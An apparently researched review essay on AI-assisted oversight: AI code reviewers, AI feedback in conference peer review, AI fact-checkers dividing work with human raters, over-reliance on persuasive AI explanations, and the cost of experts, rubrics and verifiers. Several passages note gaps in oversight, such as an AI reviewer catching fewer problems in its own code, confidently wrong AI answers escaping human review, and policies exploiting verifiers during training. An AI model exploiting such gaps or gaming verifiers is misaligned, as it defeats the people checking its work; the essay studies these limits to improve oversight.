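In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on 341 open-source Python projects. They counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project had marked the discussion as resolved on GitHub. A language model sorted the comments by subject. The last column of the table shows the share of each tool's comments that were both about functional defects (missing or wrongly implemented functions) and resolved.

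| AI reviewer | Comments resolved | Comments that were resolved and concerned a functional defect |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 73% | 13% |
| Cursor | 67% | 59% |
| Codex | 55% | 49% |

Copilot had the highest resolution rate, but its resolved comments were by far the least likely to be about defects. It more often suggested changes to documentation or other ways of writing the code. A company that judged these tools by how often developers accept their comments would favor Copilot, even if it mainly wanted to catch bugs. How easy a comment is to apply also matters, since the best predictor of resolution was whether the comment included ready-to-use replacement code.

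An unresolved comment may still be correct. Only 7% of the unresolved comments received a reply, so most have no recorded reason for being left unresolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the discussions with replies. In 24%, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. In another 24%, the developer explained that the code was deliberately written that way, and in 14%, the AI's suggestion was incorrect.

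Developers can also act on a false alarm and damage correct code. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models review short programs. The models rejected 3.7% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix. At the higher rate, if 10 out of 100 programs were buggy, the models would reject about five correct programs along with nearly all the buggy ones, so roughly a third of the rejected programs would be correct. The fixes for buggy programs passed the tests 93% of the time, but some of the edits to correct programs introduced failures, so a developer who accepted every fix would add some new bugs despite a 100% acceptance rate.

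Acceptance rates are especially hard to interpret when the AI reviews its own code. At OpenAI, authors make a change after 46% of Codex's comments on pull requests that Codex wrote entirely, compared with 53% for pull requests by people. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective, but the rates don't account for mistakes that Codex overlooks in its own code. In a separate test with limited computing time, the reviewer found a smaller share of the problems in Codex's code than in people's, though the test included only problems that people had already found.

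A better measure would be how many bugs remain after review. OpenAI says fewer merged pull requests now need a bug fix later, which is promising. But Codex was getting better at writing code over the same period, so this trend alone can't show how much the reviewer contributed.

AI comments do not seem to have reduced human reviewers' workload much. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a study of 4,335 pull requests in industry, in which developers acted on many automated comments but pull requests took longer to close on average. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, where AI had also increased the amount of code to review. Those who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up, but this doesn't prove that it fails to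 help, because the busiest people may be the most likely to use it. Of those who answered another question, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards broader concerns such as design and intent, so AI may change what people check even if it saves them little time.

### Feedback to conference reviewers

Scientific peer review offers a better test of AI comments because organizers can assign them at random. At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, an AI commented on the reviews rather than the papers. It flagged vague criticisms for reviewers to make specific, pointed to parts of the paper that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

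Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, analyzed 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. They randomly selected about half of the reviews for LLM feedback and sent it to 18,946 reviewers. The other selected reviews either needed no feedback or had suggestions generated for them that failed automatic quality checks. Of the reviewers who got feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. At least 22% of everyone selected for feedback revised, including those who received none, so the feedback clearly caused many revisions.

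Reviewers adopted about 18% of the AI's suggestions, as measured by a language model that compared the original and revised reviews. Revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Across everyone selected for feedback, including the majority who changed nothing, reviews grew by only 14 words more than in the control group.

Two AI researchers compared the old and new versions of reviews, without knowing which was which, to judge whether the revisions were improvements. They preferred the new version in 89 of 100 cases. But Thakkar and colleagues had chosen these cases from reviewers who adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result describes the most receptive reviewers. The new versions were probably also longer, and an earlier study that Thakkar and colleagues cite found that length strongly influences people who judge reviews.

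A more specific comment isn't always better founded. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed out that the paper already seemed to report results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked for results on Llama 3. The AI also rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because it was allowed to do so only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. Like the designers of OpenAI's code reviewer, its designers accepted that it would miss some problems in order to avoid false alarms. The trial therefore mostly tested whether AI can make reviews clearer, and provides much less evidence on whether it can make them more accurate.

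### AI reviews of scientific papers

The organizers of AAAI-26, another large AI conference, added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in the main track. These reviews were clearly labeled, gave no score and replaced no human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and senior committee members. About 2,000 of the responses concerned AI reviews, and the rest concerned human ones.

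On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising new points. The AI reviews did worse on three of the nine criteria. Respondents thought these reviews overemphasized minor issues, made more technical errors of their own and gave slightly more unhelpful suggestions.

These are opinions from people who chose to respond, and authors were more favorable to the AI than committee members. Authors may also find criticism easier to appreciate when it comes without a score. Among committee members, 47% thought the AI review had found concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, but 49% thought it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

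Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected more careful judgments. They asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The journals' reviewers had written some of the criticisms, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro had written the others. For each criticism, a scientist with expertise in the paper's field decided whether it was correct, then whether it was significant, and finally whether it came with enough evidence. The scientists spent 469 hours on this, or nearly 10 minutes per criticism.

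GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models did about as well as that reviewer. All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

The format of the reviews probably helped the AI. Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five criticisms and asked for supporting quotations, while the human reviews averaged almost nine criticisms and had no set format. A reviewer who lists typographical errors after the main objections will have a lower average score than one who stops there. The human reviewers might have scored higher with the same limit and format.

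About a quarter of the AI's criticisms raised issues that none of the paper's human reviewers had mentioned, which is a good reason to add an AI review. Adding several is less useful because criticisms from two different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Most of the AI's incorrect criticisms came from unfamiliarity with a subfield's methods, losing track of material in long papers and supplements, or exaggerating minor issues. If several models share these weaknesses, their agreement could make a false criticism look more credible to an editor.

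### Whether decisions improve

The ICLR trial had little visible effect on decisions. The conference accepted 32.3% of the papers for which at least one review had been selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewers selected for feedback were slightly more likely to change a score, but the average change in scores did not differ significantly. The feedback produced somewhat more discussion. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to the selected reviewers, whose replies were 5.5% longer.

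A conference can accept the same share of papers while choosing better or worse ones, so an unchanged acceptance rate doesn't mean that decisions stayed equally good. A changed rate wouldn't show whether they got better or worse either. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025) found that reviews written with AI assistance raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance at ICLR in 2024, but this may only mean that the assistance made reviewers more lenient.

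At AAAI-26, 14% of the committee members who answered the survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper, while 56% said it had not. Those changes could have helped substantially if the reviewers had been about to make a mistake, or done harm if the AI had misled them. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no control group. Kim's study can't show an effect on decisions either, because the journals had already accepted all 82 papers.

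Even a randomized trial would need some way to recognize a good decision. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, point out that nobody can reliably establish a paper's novelty or importance when the decision is due. Expert committees' decisions are also a poor standard for judging which decisions are correct. Kim and colleagues recount that in 2014 and 2021 the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

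Technical errors are easier to study because researchers can plant them. Biswas and colleagues introduced weaknesses into published papers, and their AI reviewer detected more of them than a model with a simple prompt did. But they tested the AI without human reviewers. A trial that gave such papers to human reviewers, with and without the AI's report, could show whether its comments keep people from approving flawed work.

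## Fact-checking with an AI assistant

Fact-checking is a good task for testing whether AI help improves people's verdicts, because careful checkers can usually establish whether a statement is true. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, compared people, an AI and combinations of the two at fact-checking 1,918 sentences. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot, Gemini, gave in real conversations in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

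The researchers recruited raters from Prolific, selecting them for general competence rather than skill in fact-checking. The raters judged whether each sentence was accurate and could search the web. In the first wave, 475 people took part, which gave about 5.5 usable ratings per sentence.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human-written fact-checks. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, explained how they bore on each claim, and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the majority verdict of the remaining 33 or so. The AI's confidence was the share of these outputs that gave the majority verdict, so if 24 of 33 called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.73.

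Working alone, the AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and an individual rater on 75.1%. The raters' majority verdict was right on 80.6%. Jain and colleagues give 84.7% for the majority in an appendix, but both figures are lower than the AI's.

### Dividing the work by confidence

The AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore let the AI decide the other 1,638 sentences and left these 280 to people.

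The AI's overall accuracy implies that it was right on about 1,513 (92.4%) of the 1,638 sentences it decided. The raters were right on about 200 of the other 280, which brings the total to 1,713 correct verdicts, or 89.3%. In a later run, raters could see the AI's search results and the evidence it had quoted, and their majority was right on 237 (84.5%) of the 280 sentences. That raises the total to 1,750, or 91.2%, which matches the reported 91.3% to within rounding.

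Dividing the work with unaided raters removed about 13% of the errors that the AI made alone, and dividing it with raters who saw the evidence removed about 29%. In general, the gain in accuracy over the AI alone is

q × (h − a)

where q is the share of items that people decide, h is their accuracy on those items, and a is the AI's accuracy on the same items. With unaided raters, this was 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 percentage points. The gain can therefore be large only if people are clearly better than the AI on a sizeable group of items, and the AI's confidence identifies that group.

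Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff of 0.62 because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones. But a range of other cutoffs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

A more serious problem is that the AI made about 125 of its 236 errors on sentences that no human rater checked. Even if raters had correctly judged all 280 sentences they received, total accuracy would have been only 93.5%. Jain and colleagues did not train a model on the combined verdicts. If a developer did, the model could learn to make more of the false statements that the AI checker confidently accepts, and no rater would see them.

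### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers also tested which parts of the AI's output raters should see. They checked for over-reliance and for under-reliance, where raters make mistakes even when the AI's verdict is right.

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, worked over the same period. One had no help, and the other nine saw different parts or arrangements of the AI's output. The table gives individual raters' average accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for five of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

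| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

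Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that made raters more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but made raters worse than chance when it was wrong. Raters also relied too much on a verdict shown with only a confidence score, even though the display showed that the AI's confidence was low.

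A person who sees the evidence an AI retrieved, but not its verdict, may interpret that evidence correctly even when the AI did not. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) examined another automated fact-checker, which made 62 errors on claims for which relevant evidence existed. In 56 of those cases, it had retrieved all the evidence it needed.

The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts is well established in this experiment (p < 0.001). The benefit of showing evidence is less certain (p = 0.023), especially since the researchers compared nine forms of help with no help. If all nine had no effect, the chance of at least one result this strong would be nearly one in five.

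In a simple form of debate, the AI gave raters two opposing fact-checks, one for the sentence's accuracy and one against it. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they did not benefit from it either, and their average accuracy was the lowest of the ten groups. Many may have ignored the fact-checks because together they were twice as long as the next longest form of help. The AI also had not been trained to argue both sides.

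Paying for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance. Some additional groups of raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right. Among unaided raters, the bonus raised accuracy from 61% to 67% on sentences that the AI got wrong, but overall accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

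### How much of the gain was practice

The groups in the table above were too small for reliable majority verdicts, so Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with search results and evidence. They opened this run to everyone who had taken part before, and compared the 91.3% total from it with the 89.3% from unaided raters in the first wave. The two-point difference may therefore reflect practice as well as evidence.

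A third wave makes it possible to estimate the effect of practice, because by then many raters had more experience with this task or with similar ones for other teams.

| Raters | Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences | Total accuracy with the AI deciding the rest |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, no help | – | 89.3% |
| Second wave, no help | 67.3% | – |
| Second wave, evidence | 73.3% | – |
| Extra run, evidence, open to earlier raters | 75.1% | 91.3% |
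| Third wave, no help | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Third wave, evidence | – | 90.5% |
| Third wave, evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

In the second wave, evidence raised individual accuracy by six points. Practice can't easily explain this, because the groups worked at the same time and the researchers had spread earlier participants evenly among them. But by the third wave, unaided raters had improved by almost seven points and did about as well as the earlier raters who had seen evidence. Some of that improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

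Once raters had this experience, evidence raised total accuracy only from 90.3% to 90.5%, which is about four more sentences judged correctly. Practice probably accounts for at least half of the original two-point difference, since unaided raters gained a full point between the first and third waves, even though each sentence received fewer ratings (3.6 instead of about 5.5), which makes a majority verdict less reliable. The exact share is unknown because no unaided group worked alongside the extra run.

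The AI's verdicts became more harmful as raters improved. In the second wave, showing raters everything, including the AI's confidence, made no significant difference to overall accuracy. In the third, it lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so following it could lower accuracy more for practised raters than for less practised ones.

### Convincing but wrong explanations

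An earlier experiment found the same danger with a weaker AI. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge claims that others had written to be hard to check against Wikipedia. Half the claims were true. One group saw only the claims. Three other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), or both. The last group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The table splits each group's accuracy by whether the one-sided explanation reached the right verdict.

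| What people saw | All claims | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | – | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for both sides | – | 73% | 56% | – |

People had almost the same overall accuracy with explanations as with passages, and explanations saved them a minute and a half per claim. But when the explanation was wrong, people who relied on it did much worse than those who had no help. Many said it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. People who noticed an error often caught it because the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation labeled a claim about a burial false, then included details that supported it.

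Showing people the passages along with the explanation did not clearly solve the problem. When the explanation was wrong, their accuracy was 43%, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages, though the groups were so small that the difference may be due to chance. People who saw both took as long as those who saw only the passages, so they evidently did not just skip to the verdict.

These figures suggest when it makes sense to show a verdict. In Jain's second wave, adding reasoning and verdicts to the evidence raised accuracy by 6.7 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 where it was wrong. If the AI is right on a share a of the items, the gain outweighs the loss when

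6.7 × a > 19 × (1 − a)

or when a is above about 74%. But once a is above about 76%, the AI alone is more accurate than people who see its verdict. Applying the same calculation to explanations and passages in Si's experiment gives a range of about 70% to 73%. Showing the verdict is therefore the most accurate choice only in a narrow range. Below it, people do better with evidence alone, and above it, they lower the AI's accuracy. This is a rough estimate, since it assumes that people would respond in the same way to a better or worse AI.

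Showing people the AI's verdicts is especially risky when the work is split by confidence, because people then receive the items on which the AI is least likely to be right. A developer who tested the verdicts on all the items could conclude that they helped, then find that they did harm on the items people had to decide.

### Arguments on both sides

Sometimes raters have no evidence to look up. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied this with difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian university entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics but could seldom solve the problems. Each judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong by design. They were split into five groups of 25 and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

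| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Explanation of why it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The third column is the false positive rate, which was highest with one-sided explanations and lowest with arguments on both sides. The last column is what Palod and colleagues call "false trust", which was highest when people saw no explanation. One-sided explanations made people accept slightly more wrong answers but many more right ones, so a larger share of the answers people accepted were right.

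Showing arguments on both sides led to about 13% fewer false positives than showing only the answer. But with about 100 wrong answers per group, this difference is only about one standard error. Participants called the one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time and the two-sided ones 72%, so a developer who chose between them by asking users would probably pick the one-sided explanations, which led to more false positives.

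In all three tests of two-sided arguments, they reduced over-reliance, but people also benefited less when the AI was right. In Si's experiment, two-sided explanations raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims it had got right. A model can also argue well for a false claim. When asked to support a claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, ChatGPT invented the ranking and attributed it to Wikipedia. Two-sided arguments seem most useful when raters can't consult evidence directly.

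An AI's verdicts may do less harm if raters can easily check them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two evidence documents on the same screen. Participants opened far more of the evidence than people usually do when an AI only provides links, and 64% read both documents for every claim. They still accepted the AI's verdict 36% of the time when it was wrong and 73% when it was right. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

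The setup probably encouraged caution. Participants could either use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research, so they could reject a verdict without reaching one of their own. Everyone saw a verdict, so there was no comparison group that saw only the evidence.

### Experts who score before seeing the AI's opinion

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), people judged before seeing the AI's output, whereas in the studies of CriticGPT and of pre-marked translation errors they started from it. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed, and could change their own scores.

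The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that differed by at least two points. The experts knew that the AI could make mistakes, but not that anyone had planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and with 10% of the AI's sound scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, which were the largest, so even serious AI mistakes are not always obvious to experts.

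Experts who missed an error in the AI's score rarely copied it, because they seldom changed their own scores. They revised 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was sound. Only about one in six of the revisions in response to planted errors moved towards the wrong score, which is less than 4% of all the experts' scores on those items. Scoring the items before seeing the AI's scores probably protected the experts from over-reliance, although the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores from the start.

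The average error in the experts' scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's unaltered output, a reduction of 16%. Part of this reduction may come from scoring the same videos twice, since no group rescored them without the AI. The researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used only the experts' original scores as the reference, the improvement shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10.

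The AI sometimes caught errors that every expert had missed. One biology video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts had initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. When the AI's score is far from the expert's, a developer could send the item to a second specialist instead of relying on the first to change their mind.

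*DeepFact* (Huang, 2026) used disagreements in a similar way to check claims in long research reports written by AI. Specialists with PhD-level training were right on only 60.8% of the test claims when they worked alone. When an AI checker then disagreed with a recorded verdict, it had to submit evidence, and an auditor decided whether to change the verdict. After four rounds, accuracy reached 90.9%, a 77% reduction in errors. Some of the gain may come from rechecking difficult claims several times, but the result suggests that specialists can make good use of an AI's opinion when it comes with evidence and concerns a particular disagreement.

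### Other tasks and newer models

Two follow-up studies led by Jain found much less benefit from splitting the work by confidence. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used 1,586 questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading and the detection of deception. On the held-out test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of ordinary raters was right 49.9% of the time. The best split reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

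In the formula above, both q and h − a had become small. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying them. On the deception tasks, the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The best ways of splitting the work therefore left at least 93% of the questions to the AI.

Xu and colleagues also showed raters the AI's two most likely answers when its confidence was low. Raters' accuracy on these questions rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI alone. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had got right, where raters improved by 17 points. Where the AI was wrong, they improved by only five points, which could be due to chance.

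The second follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), used tasks on which people and AI were more evenly matched. Across 3,957 items, the majority vote of unaided raters was right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so always choosing the right source when they disagreed would have given 78% accuracy. But practical methods for choosing between people and AI were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using whichever was better overall.

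Help from the AI also made the human verdicts much less valuable, because raters were right less often where the AI was wrong. Unaided majorities were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, but only 20.6% when raters saw three candidate answers from the model. With Gemini, which broke each task into smaller questions and usually filled in the answers, the share fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one set of tasks, raters judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Unaided raters misjudged 10% of the unsafe plans, compared with 19% and 15% for raters with the two kinds of help. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because raters with help did better where the AI was right. The researchers did not assign raters to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the fall on items the AI got wrong.

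Both follow-ups showed raters the AI's verdicts, while the most successful help in the DeepMind study left verdicts out. Shi and colleagues suggest returning to evidence without verdicts, or asking raters for their own judgment before they see the AI's. They recommend testing these methods on answers that the AI judges confidently but wrongly, because dividing the work by the AI's confidence would keep those answers from human raters.

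## What expert time, rubric writing and critics cost

A remedy that catches many errors may still be too expensive to use on every answer. Developers pay specialists by the hour and pay for verifiers and critics by the amount of text they process, so the price per answer ranges from hundreds of dollars to less than a cent.

### What raters earn and what developers pay

In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to train and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Most of this work pays far less. AITraining.jobs, a job board, puts the median across all kinds of work at $50 an hour. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, gives median advertised rates by recruiting platform. In early December 2026, for jobs in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the median was $300 an hour at Surge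 AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The site benefits when such work looks well paid, and advertised rates don't show how many hours people get.

General raters earn much less than specialists. Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers, paid people labelling data for Meta $21 an hour until it cut their pay to $16 in late 2025, according to the website AI Productivity. A dermatologist could earn up to $250 an hour through the same company.

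Developers who hire expert raters through a company such as Mercor also pay for that company's share. Sacra, a research service for investors, estimates that 60 to 70% of what Mercor's customers spend goes to contractors, so a developer pays roughly 1.5 times what the rater receives. Sacra also reports that experts earn more than $85 an hour on average, so an hour of their time would cost a developer about $130.

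Nobody has good statistics on total spending. *Feeding the machine*, an investigation in The Verge, cites rough estimates from investors and insiders that put 2025 spending above $10 billion, most of it by about five companies. The notes to *The Data Factory*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with the head of Labelbox, put spending at over a billion dollars for each leading Western laboratory. Labelbox sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in making the market look large.

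Mercor, one supplier, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to financial documents cited in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. The Information also reports that annualized revenue from AI training at Handshake, a competitor, rose from $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion.

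Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 per person, or an hour and a half at $85 an hour, so most contractors either work few hours or earn well below the average expert rate. The claimed total is also higher than the revenue figures suggest. If 60 to 70% of first-half revenue went to contractors, they received only $2.0 to $2.4 million a day. Payouts may have grown quickly by August, or the two figures may count different things.

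These sums pay for much more than catching errors, since contractors also write model answers and build practice tasks. Computing can be a small part of the cost of developing a model. Thomson Reuters adapted an existing open-weight model for legal, tax and news work, and Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, estimate the total cost at about $40 million, including staff, computing and pay for specialists. The final training run cost under $450,000. They do not report the specialists' share separately, but most of the money went to research and engineering that the company can reuse.

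### Hours of work behind a rubric

*ProfBench*, by Wang, Jung and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), gives the clearest figures for how long it takes to write rubrics. The company had specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting create 80 tasks that call for a report of several pages. One task is to write an investment memo on how a vaccination fund raises money on capital markets. The specialist spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, writing it and its criteria and then grading three models' answers.

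The whole set therefore took 800 to 1,600 hours for about 2,450 criteria, or 20 to 40 minutes per criterion. At $130 an hour, it would have cost between $100,000 and $210,000, not counting pay for the reviewers who checked each stage. Those reviewers marked 41% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point.

Rubrics for longer projects take even more work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test in which AI agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. Its rubrics contain 8,316 criteria, an average of 416 per paper. Each rubric took an expert several full days, and the whole process, including review by one of the paper's original authors, took weeks.

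*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 19,356 criteria for 1,100 legal and financial questions, collected from 182 professionals. At ProfBench's pace, this work would have taken 6,300 to 12,600 hours and cost $0.8 to $1.6 million. These estimates are probably too high, because PRBench's questions were shorter and the ProfBench hours include grading. Independent specialists later accepted 94% of the criteria as sound. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells expert data and gains if developers think such rubrics are worth buying.

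Training needs far more rubrics than testing does. Mahmoud's medical runs used about 12,500 prompts. Having experts write rubrics for that many prompts would cost $16 to $33 million at ProfBench's pace, and $1.6 million even if each rubric took only an hour. Machine-written rubrics will therefore probably remain common in training, despite their gaps.

### Strong and weak verifiers

Once a rubric exists, a model can apply it cheaply. People needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at reproducing a paper. At $130 an hour, 30 hours of grading costs $3,900. The table compares verifiers on PaperBench and ProfBench at 2025 prices. Both scores measure agreement with human graders, but the ProfBench score also drops if a verifier favors particular models' answers.

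| Test | Verifier | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, one attempt | GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| PaperBench, one attempt | GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 |
| PaperBench, one attempt | o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| PaperBench, one attempt | o1 | $830 | 0.84 |
| ProfBench, half the data | GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | $0.50 | 76.7 |
| ProfBench, half the data | GPT-OSS-120B, effort varied by subject | $0.70 | 78.2 |
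| ProfBench, half the data | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $41.46 | 78.2 |

The cheapest verifier on PaperBench was poor value compared with random verdicts, which would have scored 0.49. But beyond a certain point, paying more barely improved the score, as o1 cost over 12 times as much as o3-mini and scored only 0.01 higher. On ProfBench, GPT-OSS-120B matched Gemini for less than 2% of the price, although Wang, Jung and colleagues chose its effort settings after seeing which worked best on the same data. Akyürek and colleagues picked o4-mini because it was cheaper than GPT-4.1 and agreed with specialists equally well. Both models did so almost as often as the specialists agreed with one another.

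Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to each of 12,500 prompts, and a verifier checks each answer against 20 criteria. At ProfBench's prices, the four million verdicts would cost about $45,000 with Gemini and under $800 with GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier that greatly reduced false credits in Mahmoud's experiments. Even Gemini would cost far less than paying specialists to write the rubrics. However, verifiers that score equally well on fixed answers may not be equally reliable when a policy trains against them, as Wang's experiment with school maths showed.

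### The cost of catching one more error

Specialists, general raters with a critic, and critics alone can be compared by having each recheck answers that ordinary raters have already approved. Let e be the share of those answers that are wrong, k the cost of checking one answer, and r the share of wrong answers that the check catches. The check also rejects a share b of the good answers, and each such false alarm does harm worth c dollars. The cost per additional error caught is then

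(k + (1 − e) × b × c) / (e × r)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 approved answers are wrong, and assume the following:

- **Specialist:** costs $130 an hour and takes 30 minutes per answer (the contractors in the CriticGPT study took about 50), catches 60% of the errors and rejects 5% of the good answers.
- **General rater with a critic:** costs $30 an hour and takes 20 minutes, plus 50 cents for the critic, catches 50% and rejects 10%.
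- **Critic alone:** costs 50 cents per answer, catches 50% and rejects 20%.

The prices are based on the pay rates above, except the critic's, which is a cautious guess. The catch rates and false alarm rates are also guesses, because the studies of these remedies used different tasks. The rater is assumed to remove some of the critic's false complaints without finding new errors, much as the contractors did with CriticGPT's comments.

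| Who checks | Errors caught | Good answers rejected | Cost per error if false alarms are harmless | If each false alarm costs $200 | If each false alarm costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 120 | 40 | $542 | $608 | $875 |
| General rater with critic | 100 | 80 | $105 | $265 | $905 |
| Critic alone | 100 | 160 | $5 | $325 | $1,605 |

Which option is cheapest depends on how much a false alarm costs. The critic alone is cheapest when a false alarm costs less than $125, the general rater with a critic between $125 and about $940, and the specialist above that. A false alarm costs almost nothing if the developer can discard the rejected answer and generate another. It costs much more if it teaches the policy to avoid good but unusual answers, though nobody knows how to put a dollar figure on that harm.

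The share of wrong answers affects the ranking less. If only 2% of the approved answers are wrong, a specialist costs about $5,400 per error even when false alarms are harmless, but the ranking in each of the last three columns stays the same.

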